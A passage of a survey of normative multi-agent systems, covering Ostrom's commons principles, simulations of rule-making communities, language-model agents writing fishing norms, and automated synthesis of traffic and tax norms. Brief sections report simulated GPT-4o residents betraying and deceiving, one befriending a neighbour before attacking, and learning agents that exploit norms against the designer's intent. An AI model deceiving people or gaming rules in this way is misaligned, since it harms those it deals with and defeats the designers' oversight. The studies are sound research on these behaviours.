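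In return, the bricklayer has much more freedom. It can choose its materials and methods, subcontract the work, or miss a deadline because the ground has flooded. A buyer in Fishmarket can choose little more than which lots to bid for, at what price, and when to come and go. Changing the market can also mean rewriting protocols. Noriega hard-wired the staff's rules into one version of his software, which made it efficient but inflexible. He also sketched an alternative in which staff agents read their rules as data, so that a designer could change their behaviour without reprogramming them.

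OperA, a model Virginia Dignum introduced in 2004, combines features of both approaches. It divides an organisation's work into scenes, as Fishmarket does, but a designer can describe a scene by its landmarks, the results agents must reach along the way. Agents can then choose how to get from one landmark to the next. Each agent agrees to a contract when it takes on a role, so two agents can hold the same role on different terms. OMNI, a related model, adds a way to translate abstract norms into rules specific enough for software to check.

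The effort of monitoring depends on what the system has to observe. Governors must check every message from every agent, but this takes little computation, and blocked messages leave no violations to investigate. The house-building platform has fewer events to follow, mainly commitments, finished goals and missed deadlines, but it relies on agents to report that a wall is finished. If Giacomo doubts a report, he has to pay someone to look at the wall. This inspection resembles the admitter's work at Blanes, and neither regimentation nor enforcement removes the need for it.

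The house-building example is a demonstration program, so it provides no evidence about how real contractors would respond to such obligations. Both examples also rely on a designer to write the rules beforehand, whereas members of some communities make their own.

### When a norm addresses a group

Moise attaches norms to roles, which causes difficulty when several agents hold the same role. Suppose there are two bricklayers and Giacomo needs only one of them to build the walls. The platform can place both under an obligation to commit, which lasts until one of them does. If neither commits in time, both have violated an obligation, even though one commitment would have been enough.

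Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, point out that most formal models can express only norms for individuals, even when the rule names a role. They compare two rules. One requires members of a conference's programme committee to return their reviews by a deadline, and every member has to do so. The other requires members of a project team to file a report within 48 hours of a meeting, but one report is enough.

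They distinguish three sets of agents that a norm can affect. The addressees are the agents the norm applies to, the actors are those who must act or refrain from acting, and the responsible agents are those who can be punished if the norm is violated. With an individual norm, all three are usually the same agent. When children under 16 have a duty to attend school, the children are the addressees and the actors, but their parents are responsible. If a removal company hires specialists to move a piano, the company is the addressee and the responsible party, and the specialists are the actors.

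Both acting and responsibility can fall on each individual, on a representative or on the group as a whole, which gives nine combinations. Aldewereld and colleagues illustrate them with everyday cases:

| Who must act | Individuals take the blame | A representative takes the blame | The whole group takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | Reviewers must each return their reviews on time | Employees do a task, and management answers for mistakes | Each child must clean a worktable, or the class loses its break |
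| A representative | A group leader must hand in a report, or every student in the group fails | A secretary takes minutes, and the chair answers for them | The child who broke a flowerpot must confess, or the class loses its break |
| The group together | No more than three children may enter a shop together | Doctoral students must pack their supervisor's belongings for a move, or the supervisor takes the blame | The class must clean the room together, or it loses its break |

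The rows differ in how much the agents have to coordinate. Reviewers can work at different times as long as they all meet the deadline, but people lifting a table have to lift at the same moment. Giving each person a separate obligation to lift would not capture this requirement. Aldewereld and colleagues therefore provide a formal notation for group norms and a method for an agent to work out whether a norm addresses it, requires it to act or makes it responsible.

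The columns determine who has a reason to supervise. If Giacomo makes one contractor responsible for keeping the site tidy, that contractor will want to check on the others. If he fines all of them whenever he finds rubble, he doesn't need to find out who left it, but the careful contractors pay too. They may pressure the culprit if they know who it is. Otherwise, they can only clean up after somebody else, accept the fine or refuse to work for Giacomo again.

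## Communities that share a resource and make their own rules

Giacomo can penalise his contractors because he owns the plot and pays for the work. Nobody owns the fish in a bay, and each boat that takes more leaves less for the others. Game theorists predicted that self-interested users would use up such a common-pool resource, even though this would leave them all worse off. The usual remedies for this "tragedy of the commons" were private ownership and state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities of fishers, herders and irrigators that relied on neither. They made and enforced their own rules, in some places for centuries.

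### How the fishers of Alanya shared their waters

One of her cases, which she took from fieldwork by Fikret Berkes, is Alanya, on the Turkish coast. About a hundred fishers worked there in small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, and the competition was raising their costs. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system:

1. Each September, the fishers list everyone with a licence and name every usable spot. The spots are far enough apart that one boat's nets do not block the fish from the next.
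2. The fishers draw lots for their starting spots.
3. Until January, each boat moves one spot east every day. After that the boats move west, because the fish have started migrating in the other direction.

Every boat therefore gets its turn at the best spots. The system also needs no paid inspectors, because a fisher who has drawn a good spot for the day will certainly turn up to use it. That fisher has the most reason to object if someone else tries to take the spot, and will be there to catch them.

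Ostrom still rated the arrangement as fragile, because it met only some of the conditions that she found in the longest-lived institutions. She summarised these conditions in eight principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules for taking from the resource and contributing to it suit local conditions.
3. The people who live under the rules help to choose and change them.
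4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with further offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to run their own institution.
8. Large systems consist of layers, with local institutions at the base.

The principles describe what the lasting cases had in common. A later review split three of the principles into two parts each, and another study listed more than 30 factors that affect how long an institution lasts.

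### Six principles as rules for software

Software agents also share limited resources, such as the battery power of a wireless network or the electricity in a local grid. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, argue that the usual remedies for the tragedy of the commons would defeat the purpose of such systems, because they would no longer be open under a private owner or distributed under a central controller. They therefore translated Ostrom's first six principles into the Event Calculus, a logic for inferring what is true at a given time from the events that have happened.

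The translation relies on Jones and Sergot's idea of institutionalised power, which is the ability to change an official fact by performing a recognised act. For example, an agent has the power to vote if it is a member, the ballot is open and it has not already voted. A non-member can send a vote or a request for resources, but the message has no official effect. Power differs from permission. Under one version of the rules, an official has the power to expel any member but permission to expel only those whose offences have reached a set limit.

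Pitt and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with 100 members, 20 outsiders and a pool that held up to 10,000 units, like a reservoir. The rate at which the pool refilled changed every 50 steps. One member acted as head, another as monitor and another as gatekeeper. With all six principles in force, each step went as follows:

1. **Voting.** Members choose between two ways of sharing the pool. A queue gives agents what they ask for in order of arrival until the pool runs out, and a ration limits each of them to an equal share. Members generally vote for the queue when the pool is more than three-quarters full, and otherwise for the ration.
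2. **Allocation.** Members ask for 50 units on average, and the head allocates the pool by the method that won the vote.
3. **Taking.** Agents draw from the pool. Nothing physically stops a member from taking more than its allocation, or an outsider from taking without one.
4. **Monitoring.** The monitor checks either 10% or 1% of the members. Each check costs 50 units, which come out of the pool.
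5. **Sanctions.** A first offence costs a member its right to ask for resources for five steps, a second for ten and a third for fifteen. After a further offence, the gatekeeper expels the member for good.
6. **Appeals.** A member can appeal against a sanction. The head cancels it if nobody has reported the member in the previous 30 steps.

Pitt and colleagues ran each combination of principles 100 times for up to 500 steps. In the first set of runs, all members were honest but half the outsiders stole. In the second, half the members also took too much, and some took the wrong amount by mistake.

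| Who broke the rules | Principles in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 1 | Every pool ran dry at around step 140 |
| Outsiders only | 1 and 2 | A fifth of the institutions lasted more than twice as long, provided the monitor checked outsiders often |
| Outsiders only | 1 to 3 | Every institution lasted to the end |
| Outsiders and members | 1 to 3 | Four-fifths of the pools ran dry before step 140, and the rest soon after step 300 |
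| Outsiders and members | 1 to 4 | Very few pools ran dry, but well over half the members were gone |
| Outsiders and members | 1 to 5 | No pool ran dry, and many more members stayed |
| Outsiders and members | 1 to 6 | A few pools ran dry early, but even more members stayed |

Monitoring without graduated sanctions saved the pool but reduced the membership, because the gatekeeper expelled agents for a first offence even if it was a mistake. Appeals kept more members in but also let some cheats go unpunished, so a few pools failed again.

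The improvement from the third principle, voting, is harder to interpret. Without voting, an external official chose between the queue and the ration by the same reasoning that members used, but only once every 50 steps, whereas members voted at every step. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of deciding often, which an official could also have provided by deciding more often.

Monitoring could also ruin an institution. Checking 10% of the members used 500 units per step, a twentieth of a full pool. When all the members were honest, this emptied every pool before step 150, although the same members never ran out without monitoring. When half of them cheated deliberately and nobody made mistakes, every institution without monitoring failed before step 160, while 70% of those with frequent checks survived. A designer who doesn't know how honest the agents will be cannot choose the right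 amount of monitoring in advance.

The results support a narrower claim than Pitt and colleagues' conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to endure. Honest members did well without monitoring, sanctions or appeals. The simulation satisfied the seventh principle only because it contained no outside authority, and it left out the eighth. It also favoured graduated sanctions, because the programmers let agents become more compliant after a penalty. The members only chose between two methods written for them, whereas the fishers of Alanya invented their rotation.

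### Trying out a rule before adopting it

A community could avoid years of trial and error if it could predict the effects of a rule. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) built a tool to make such predictions, which they present in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*. The framework is Ostrom's general scheme for analysing social interactions. It identifies three things that shape an interaction: the physical surroundings, the characteristics of the people involved and the rules. Of these, people can change only the rules in the short term.

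A user of the tool describes all three in a logical language. Four types of rule specify who may take part, what roles they may have, what participants in each role may do and what follows from their actions. Each rule has a priority. Default rules describe what happens without regulation and have priority zero, so a new rule with a higher priority overrides them where they conflict. A program uses this description to build a game tree, a map of every sequence of moves and its result. The user can then apply game theory to predict what the participants will do, and score the likely outcomes for efficiency or social welfare.

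Montes and colleagues illustrate the tool with an example that Ostrom and two co-authors had worked out by hand in 1994. The short version of their paper, *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework (Extended Abstract)* (2023), gives the predictions for two fishers, Alice and Bob, who start on the shore and can each go to either of two fishing spots. Only the rules differ between the three cases:

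- **No added rule.** If both go to the same spot, each decides whether to stay or leave. If they make the same choice they meet again and fight, and the stronger fisher is more likely to win. The model predicts violence about half the time.
- **The first to arrive has the right to the spot.** The fights stop, but Alice and Bob now race each other to the better spot.
- **The first to announce has the right to the spot.** The rule picks one fisher at random to announce a spot, and that fisher has the right to it after going straight there. The model predicts no fights and no races, and the announcer goes where he or she said.

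The last rule works for much the same reason as the lottery at Alanya, since it settles who gets which spot before anyone leaves the shore.

The user of the tool has to propose each rule and decide how to score the results, whereas norm synthesis, which Montes and Sierra used to design tax rules, automates the search for rules. The tool's predictions also depend on a model of how people make decisions. The usual model assumes that each player chooses the best response to what the others do, but real fishers may be angrier or more forgiving than that. The user can substitute another model but then has to justify it.

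### Language models that write their own norms

Agents built on large language models can propose rules in ordinary language, so they don't need a preset list to choose from. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents could develop norms that kept a shared simulated lake productive.

Earlier experiments of this kind usually told the agents the payoffs or what would happen if everyone took too much. Gupta and colleagues wanted to avoid this because a language model's training data may include such games, so the model could reproduce the cooperative answer from them. Their agents had to work out the consequences of fishing from what happened to them and to others.

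An agent's catch depends on its effort and on how many fish remain. If the fishers leave a stock of *S* in a lake that can hold *K*, the stock in the next round is *S* + *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate. Suppose the lake can hold 100 fish. If the fishers leave 50, five new fish appear in a harsh environment (*r* = 0.2) and 15 in a rich one (*r* = 0.6). If they leave only ten in the harsh environment, fewer than two appear.

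In each round, the agents go through four stages:

1. Each agent decides how hard to fish. It also has to consume a fixed amount, and it starves if its savings run out.
2. It sees what a few others have done and how they fared, and it may pay to punish one of them.
3. It can revise its own approach and its beliefs about proper behaviour in the light of what worked for others. This is the social learning in the title.
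4. Each agent proposes a norm in a sentence or so, and all of them vote. The winning norm goes to everyone word for word and guides fishing and punishment in the next round.

The agents judge for themselves whether somebody has broken the norm, and no program checks their catches against it. A vague norm can therefore mean different things to different agents.

Gupta and colleagues first ran the game with simple rule-following agents to check that it reproduced known findings about people. When they switched off punishment at round 15, cooperation collapsed faster, as it does in human groups. They then tested seven language models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B. Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones. Each society began with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture. An altruistic agent might start with "Preserve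 the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

The main measure was survival time, the number of rounds before the stock fell too low or the first agent starved. The second was efficiency, the total catch as a share of the most the lake could sustain. Each combination of model, environment and starting norms had ten runs of up to 50 rounds.

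In the harsh environment, societies of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they began with altruistic norms. Societies of the smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever norms they began with. But the differences between models were modest, and only the one between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B was statistically reliable in pairwise tests.

The models differed more clearly in the rich environment. DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model and often reached round 50. Its agents adjusted their fishing effort quickly, and after round 40 they cautiously raised it. Societies of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting norms. They settled early on cautious norms and kept to them, although more fish were available. Some altruistic societies of smaller models fished so little that an agent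 starved.

Agreement did not guarantee success either. At the end of a run, the Claude Sonnet 4 agents held very similar norms, which closely matched the group's norm, but the level of fishing they had agreed on was too low.

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure for three of the models. Societies with neither voting nor social learning lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only social learning 18, and those with only voting 27. Imitation can do harm because the agent with the biggest catch this week may be the one emptying the lake. Voting alone worked best in societies that started out selfish, which lasted 38 rounds. It did little for GPT-4o. Its societies lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models.

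This is better evidence of rule-making than the earlier simulation provides, because the agents wrote the norms themselves. But Gupta and colleagues designed the institution, deciding that there would be proposals, votes and punishments. In Ostrom's terms, the agents chose the rules for fishing under a fixed constitution. Ten runs of 50 rounds also provide little evidence about whether such norms would last, and Gupta and colleagues warn that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts.

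### What the members value

The starting norms mattered less in these experiments than the choice of model, but the agents could abandon those norms. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents values that lasted throughout the simulation. The community, CIVA, had 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o.

Each day, the residents choose which of three factories to work in, and the workers at a factory share its output equally. A factory with too few workers produces little, but crowding reduces each worker's share. Residents can also look for better work, send messages, give resources away or attack one another. Each resident needs about one unit a day to survive, and the factories together can produce at most 25, so even perfect cooperation would barely support everyone.

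Zhang and colleagues used prompt instructions to strengthen or remove each of the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. They measured the average population over the whole run as a share of the starting population. Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, while strengthening either stabilised it. Strengthening power (the desire for status and control over others), stimulation or tradition kept the population low. The result for tradition surprised the researchers because many cultures prize it.

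Conformity, the value most closely related to following norms, had almost no effect. But CIVA has no procedure for adopting norms, so it cannot show how much conformity would matter in a community like Alanya.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many residents held a value, and the effects were often sudden. The average population dropped sharply once about a quarter of the residents lacked benevolence, but a similar drop came only when about three-quarters were power-minded. For most values, the largest changes came when about half the residents were affected. A community could therefore survive with a few members who held harmful values, but fail after admitting a few more.

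They measured how close a community was to failing by estimating the population at which it was stable and the lower level from which it tended to collapse. The gap between the two was 19 residents in the ordinary community, but only about five when nobody was benevolent. Removing the value of power narrowed the gap to 11, although strengthening that value was also harmful. A designer therefore cannot make a community safe simply by removing values that sound dangerous.

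The residents' behaviour helps to explain these results. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the logs for betrayal, deception and other behaviours. Betrayal and deception were much more common in communities with more power-minded residents (a correlation of 0.87 for each). In one run without benevolence, a resident sent friendly messages to a weaker neighbour to make it less wary, then attacked. Benevolence, however, was associated with more flattery.

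The best mix also depends on which outcome is measured. Strengthening tradition slightly reduced the population but made residents more cooperative and their resources more equal. Strengthening benevolence lowered average output a little.

Zhang and colleagues designed CIVA as a stress test in which scarcity makes cooperation unusually important. They found similar patterns with another model but warn that the exact tipping points vary. The labels for deception and betrayal also may not accurately reflect what the agents were trying to do, because one language model was interpreting the behaviour of another.

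### Outsiders

These studies suggest that members can create workable norms for themselves, at least in simulations and under a procedure that someone else designed. They give much less evidence that the norms will be good for outsiders. The lake and factory simulations have no outsiders. In the model of Alice and Bob, a fisher barred from taking part would have no moves in the game, and the community could leave his losses out of its score.

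Pitt and colleagues do include outsiders, but as a threat. A member could offend three times before facing expulsion, and could appeal each time. The gatekeeper removed an outsider from the simulation after a single detected theft, with no appeal. Pitt and colleagues did this for experimental purposes and do not recommend it as policy. Still, they measured success by how long the institution lasted and how many members it kept, so the institution could not be rated worse for how it treated outsiders.

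Ostrom's principles would also suit a cartel. Suppose the fishers of a port agree to limit their catch to raise prices. They can have a clear list of members, vote on quotas, watch one another and fine repeat offenders more heavily. The fish stock may benefit, but people in the town pay more for fish. Under the seventh principle, outside authorities should respect the fishers' right to govern themselves, but the customers may have no one else to complain to.

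The eighth principle is a partial remedy. If a village upstream takes too much water, a council for the whole valley can give the farmers downstream a vote. Pitt and colleagues left this kind of layering for future work. Layering would help only outsiders who get a seat on the council. The customers of a cartel would still need someone other than its members to make and enforce the rules.

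## Rules for a road junction, generated automatically

An outside rule-maker can be a program rather than a person. The program watches the agents, detects when something goes wrong and issues a rule to stop it from happening again. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presented one such program, IRON, and tested it on simulated cars at a road junction. IRON is an example of norm synthesis, and its objective is to prevent collisions.

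Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws had the same purpose, but their designer had to know every possible state before the robots started. IRON starts with no norms and adds them while the cars are driving. It doesn't need a view of the whole junction at once or access to the cars' programs. The designer still has to supply a way to recognise a collision, a vocabulary for writing norms, and a way to tell which norms apply to a car.

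### The junction

Two roads, each with one lane in each direction, cross on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. At every tick, the simulation's unit of time, three new cars enter and each car can move forward one cell. Morales and colleagues kept traffic dense so that collisions would be frequent.

A car sees three cells: one to its left, one in front and one to its right. A norm obliges a car to stop when these cells match a given description. The description gives each cell one of six values: a car heading in one of four directions, nothing, or "anything", which matches whatever is there. This gives 216 possible norms and more than 10^65 possible sets of norms, far too many to test one by one.

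### One give-way rule from start to finish

One of the norms that IRON produced obliges a car to give way to traffic from its left. It could have arisen like this:

1. Two cars crash. IRON compares the junction at that moment with the junction one tick earlier. One of the cars had seen a car on its left heading right, with nothing in front of it or to its right, and had driven on.
2. IRON writes a norm that would have prevented the crash: a car that sees exactly this must stop.
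3. IRON sends the norm to every car. The cars can disobey, and in the main experiment they ignored the norms 30% of the time.
4. Whenever the norm applies to a car, IRON records whether the car obeyed and whether a crash followed.
5. If the norm performs badly for long enough, IRON deactivates it. If it performs well, IRON keeps it and looks for similar norms to merge it with.
6. Other crashes have meanwhile produced norms that differ only in what is to the car's right. When IRON has every version and all of them perform well, it replaces them with one norm that has "anything" in the right-hand cell. It later does the same for the cell in front. The final norm obliges a car to stop whenever a car on its left is heading right.

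If one of the specific versions later performs badly, IRON splits the general norm again and reactivates only the versions that work.

IRON gives each norm two scores. Effectiveness measures what happens when cars obey, and necessity measures what happens when they don't. At each tick, IRON calculates:

- effectiveness reward = safe outcomes / (safe outcomes + 5 × crashes), counting only cars that obeyed
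- necessity reward = 2 × crashes / (2 × crashes + safe outcomes), counting only cars that disobeyed

For example, if three cars obey a norm and one of them crashes, the effectiveness reward is 2/7, or about 0.29. If three cars ignore it and one crashes, the necessity reward is 2/4, or 0.5. IRON then sets each score to a weighted average of the old score and the new reward, so that one unlucky tick cannot eliminate a good norm. It deactivates a norm when either score stays below about 0.2, and merges norms only when both scores stay above about 0.6, with an allowance for how much the scores fluctuate.

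IRON can score a norm's necessity only if some cars disobey it. If every car always obeyed, IRON could never find out whether the norm was preventing crashes or just holding up traffic. This is an example of Slavkovik and colleagues' warning that an operator who makes rules unbreakable loses information about them.

### How well the rules worked

In a typical run, the first crash came at tick 13. IRON had nine norms by tick 41, when it first merged norms, and it created its last new norm at tick 3,215. A final merger at tick 3,349 left four norms, which stayed the same for the next 10,000 ticks. IRON had tried only 16 norms, in 20 different sets.

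| A car must stop when it sees | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A car on its left heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cars on its left and in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Cars in front and on its right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| A car in front heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The last norm makes a car keep its distance from the one ahead. Cars that ignore it usually come to no harm but occasionally crash, so the norm is necessary to eliminate collisions completely. The effectiveness scores are below 1 because IRON cannot identify which norm was at fault in a crash. It counts the crash against every norm that applied to the cars involved, even if the crash happened because one of the cars disobeyed a norm.

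Morales and colleagues ran this experiment 100 times, and every run ended with a stable set of norms that prevented collisions between cars that obeyed them. They also compared the four norms with traffic lights. A trip that would take 19 ticks on an empty road took about 27 under IRON's norms and 46 with the lights. But the lights gave a green light to only one of the four approaches at a time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the norms would perform against better-designed signals.

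They then varied the rate of disobedience from 10% to 90%. IRON always found a stable set when cars ignored the norms up to half the time. Above that it succeeded less often, and beyond 80% it failed completely. So IRON can learn good rules even when drivers often ignore them, but drivers who ignore the rules still crash.

*Applying IRON to a Virtual Community Scenario* uses the method outside traffic, for a community whose users share content. Mendizabal Borda (2015) also studied online communities, where the conflicts are between users, in *Automated synthesis of norms in social networks*.

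### Fewer norms and fewer restrictions

IRON is slow to generalise because it needs evidence for every specific case. If cars crash after failing to give way to ambulances and police cars, but no car ever crashes into a fire engine, IRON will never produce the rule to give way to all emergency vehicles. *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) introduced IRON's successor, SIMON, which can produce this rule from the first two cases. The designer gives SIMON a tree of categories, and SIMON merges two norms by moving up to the nearest category that covers both. If the general rule later fails for fire engines, SIMON creates the specific norm it had skipped, marks it as a failure and undoes the merger.

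Morales and colleagues ran IRON and each version of SIMON 200 times at the same junction, again with 30% disobedience. IRON's sets had about nine norms with 18 conditions in total. The best version of SIMON needed 42% fewer norms and 61% fewer conditions, with similar effectiveness and slightly lower necessity. It was also more consistent, producing only 30 different sets compared with IRON's 173, and 141 of its 200 runs ended with the same set. However, it created about 50% more norms during the process and took 14% longer to settle on a final set.

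A short list of rules can still be very restrictive. "Give way to any vehicle" is a single norm, but it restricts a driver more than several narrow ones. SIMON's usual set had five norms, which stood for 18 specific restrictions. It included both the rule to give way to the left and a rule to give way to the right. When two cars meet at a junction, the one on the left has the other on its right, so one of these rules would be enough.

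Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems*, addressed this in 2015 with a third program, LION. It looks for pairs of norms that apply to two cars that can see each other, and compares what happens when both cars obey, when only the first does and when only the second does. Once it has at least 20 observations of each, it classifies the pair:

- If crashes are about as rare when one car obeys as when both do, the norms are substitutable, and LION removes one.
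- If both cars have to obey to avoid a crash, the norms are complementary, and LION tries to keep both.

When LION chooses between two substitutable norms, it keeps one that is complementary to some other norm. Otherwise it removes the one whose loss would undo the least merging. Morales and colleagues ran LION and SIMON 200 times each. In 96% of the runs, LION's sets had on average 90% fewer substitutable pairs than SIMON's. LION's sets were about as compact and effective as SIMON's, but took more work to find.

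But a redundant rule can be a useful backup. Suppose each car independently ignores its norms 30% of the time. With both give-way rules in force, two cars crash only if both disobey, which happens in 9% of encounters. With only one rule, they crash whenever the car it applies to disobeys, which happens in 30% of encounters. LION's effectiveness score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only what happens when cars obey. A designer who expects frequent disobedience might therefore prefer SIMON's more restrictive set.

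### Would selfish drivers adopt the rules?

In all these experiments, the designer fixed the rate of disobedience, but real drivers are more likely to disobey when it benefits them. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for norms that self-interested agents would choose to follow. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, they used evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population.

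Their system treats each kind of dangerous encounter as a game. When two cars approach a junction at right angles, there are four possible norms: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. The system initially assigns each norm to a quarter of the cars and observes how they do. A car gets 0 if it crashes, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it drives on safely.

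Norms with above-average payoffs then spread. A norm's fitness is the average payoff it brings, weighted by how often a car meets users of each norm, and its share of the population changes as follows:

new share = old share + old share × (fitness of the norm − average fitness)

Morales and colleagues work through a case where half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. Cars that never give way benefit only when they are on the right and the other car stops, so their norm has a fitness of 0.25. Giving way to the right has a fitness of 0.6. The average fitness is 0.425, so the share of cars that give way to the right rises from 50% to about 59% in one generation.

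A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, nobody gains by switching. Write ρ(*a*, *b*) for the payoff to a car that uses norm *a* against a car that uses norm *b*. A norm *n* passes the test if one of these conditions holds for every alternative *m*:

- ρ(*n*, *n*) > ρ(*m*, *n*), so *n* does better than *m* against cars that use *n*
- ρ(*n*, *n*) = ρ(*m*, *n*) and ρ(*n*, *m*) > ρ(*m*, *m*), so the two do equally well against cars that use *n*, but *n* does better against cars that use *m*

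A set of norms is evolutionarily stable if every norm in it passes and all the agents have adopted the set. To apply the test to the junction, suppose every other car gives way to the right. A car that has one encounter on each side would earn:

| The car's own norm | When it is on the left | When it is on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
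| Never give way | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Give way to the left | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Giving way to the right earns the most, so it is stable. Giving way to the left is stable for the same reason if everyone else does it. The published definition is stricter. It applies the conditions to each side separately and, taken literally, would reject both rules. For example, a car on the right drives on whether its norm is to give way to the right or never to give way, so neither norm can do better than the other on that side. The test gives sensible results only if the payoffs from the two sides are added together.

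Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a smaller junction on a 7-by-7 grid. The system took 54 rounds on average to settle and found 64 different games. In ordinary encounters between two cars, the population adopted the rule to give way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%. Neither rule is better, but all cars have to follow the same one. When both cars needed to stop, for example because a wreck was blocking the road, the population always adopted a norm to give way.

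The results were less clear for cars deciding whether to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Driving on was risky but did not always cause a crash, and the cars did not always settle on the same norm. According to the paper's text, they chose to stop in 90% of cases, but its table of results gives that figure for driving on.

The researchers set the payoffs, so they decided how bad a crash is compared with a delay. They also assumed that cars always obey their current norm, and the system used the formula above to change how many cars had each norm. The results are therefore a prediction of what drivers would do if they copied whichever norm had the highest payoff, since the agents in the experiment didn't choose norms for themselves.

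### Learning norms from records

IRON treats whatever a car did one tick before a crash as the cause, but many accidents begin earlier. A driver may speed into a bend and lose control several seconds later. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) starts from a collection of recorded histories, or traces, each labelled by whether it met the system's objective.

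The objective itself often cannot serve as a norm. Ordering drivers not to collide is of little use, because they don't directly control whether they collide. Since they do control their speed, a program can propose a speed limit if the recorded collisions happen at very high speeds.

A norm in this model has three parts: a condition that activates it, the states it prohibits or requires, and a deadline. For example, once a car enters a school zone, it must not exceed 30 kilometres an hour until it leaves. The task is to find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace does.

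Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding such a norm is NP-complete, like finding Shoham and Tennenholtz's useful laws. Each part of the norm can refer to any selection of the states in the records, so even ten states allow more than a billion combinations. The proof again encodes a logic puzzle. Each letter becomes a pair of states, and the choice of which state ends a prohibition determines whether the letter is true or false.

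The result does not rule out methods that are usually fast, or methods that find a norm that fits most of the records. Sometimes no norm fits them all. For example, no norm of this form can separate a good trace from a bad one if they differ only in that a car spent one extra tick in its starting state.

Revising an existing norm is often more practical than writing a new one, because people already know and accept the existing one. Suppose drivers are used to a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, but the records show crashes at 40. A small revision would add speeds between 30 and 50 to the prohibited states and leave the rest of the norm unchanged. One way Dell'Anna and colleagues measure the size of a revision is to count the alternatives added to or removed from each part of the norm. Deciding whether a small enough revision would fit the records is also NP-complete.

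A norm that fits the records may still fail in practice, because the records show how agents behaved under the old rules. Drivers may respond to a new speed limit by taking a different road, for example. IRON avoids this problem because it keeps observing the cars after it issues a norm.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews methods for extracting norms from data and presents an algorithm that finds the arguments for and against applying a norm in a given situation. Designers would otherwise have to write the exceptions to norms by hand. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", where a learning agent exploits the norms in ways the designer did not intend. For example, if cars carrying patients may run red lights, a taxi might learn to pick up a patient just to save time.

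IRON's scores could provide a better test than a vote for norms that language models propose, like those of Gupta and colleagues' simulated fishers. But the norms would have to be precise enough for a program to tell when they apply and whether an agent has obeyed. A program could do this for "stop if a car is coming from your left" but not for "drive considerately".

### What the junction leaves out

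IRON, SIMON and LION all depend on the designer's definition of a conflict, which at the junction means a collision. Even if every car gave way to the left, drivers on a quiet road could be left waiting for a long stream of traffic from a busy one. The average delay might be short, but those drivers would do most of the waiting, and none of the scores measures whether that is fair.

The same is true of the rule about emergency vehicles. SIMON would adopt it if cars kept crashing into ambulances and police cars, but not just because patients were dying in ambulances stuck behind other traffic. The program has no information about why an ambulance's journey matters more than any other.

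Some of the same researchers soon took up this problem. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) proposed choosing norms by how much they promote the values a society prefers. Serramia Amoros (2021) still found, in *Value-aligned norm selection*, that people who set norms seldom consider moral values explicitly, even when they have ethics in mind.

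## Tax rules computed to promote equality and fairness

IRON learned to prevent collisions because its designer had given it a way to detect them. A program that promotes equality similarly needs a way to measure how equal a society is. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, provide such a measure for a simulated society that collects and redistributes taxes. Their 2022 paper extends the method to rules that serve equality and fairness together. The rules they found for equality score very well, but under them most of the tax evaders become the richest members of the society.

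### From a value to a norm

The designer first turns the value into a measurable goal by writing a value semantics function, a formula that scores any state of the society. A state scores about −1 if it strongly opposes the value, 0 if it is neutral, and about 1 if it strongly promotes the value. A computer then simulates the society many times under each set of norms it tries, scores the final state of each run, and looks for the set with the highest average score.

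The average score is the alignment of the norms with the value. Montes and Sierra write it as:

Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(out(P_N))]

N is the set of norms and v is the value. P_N is a random path, one possible history of the society under those norms, and out(P_N) is its final state. The formula f_v scores this state, and E is the average over all such paths. If three runs end in states that score 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the estimated alignment is 0.9.

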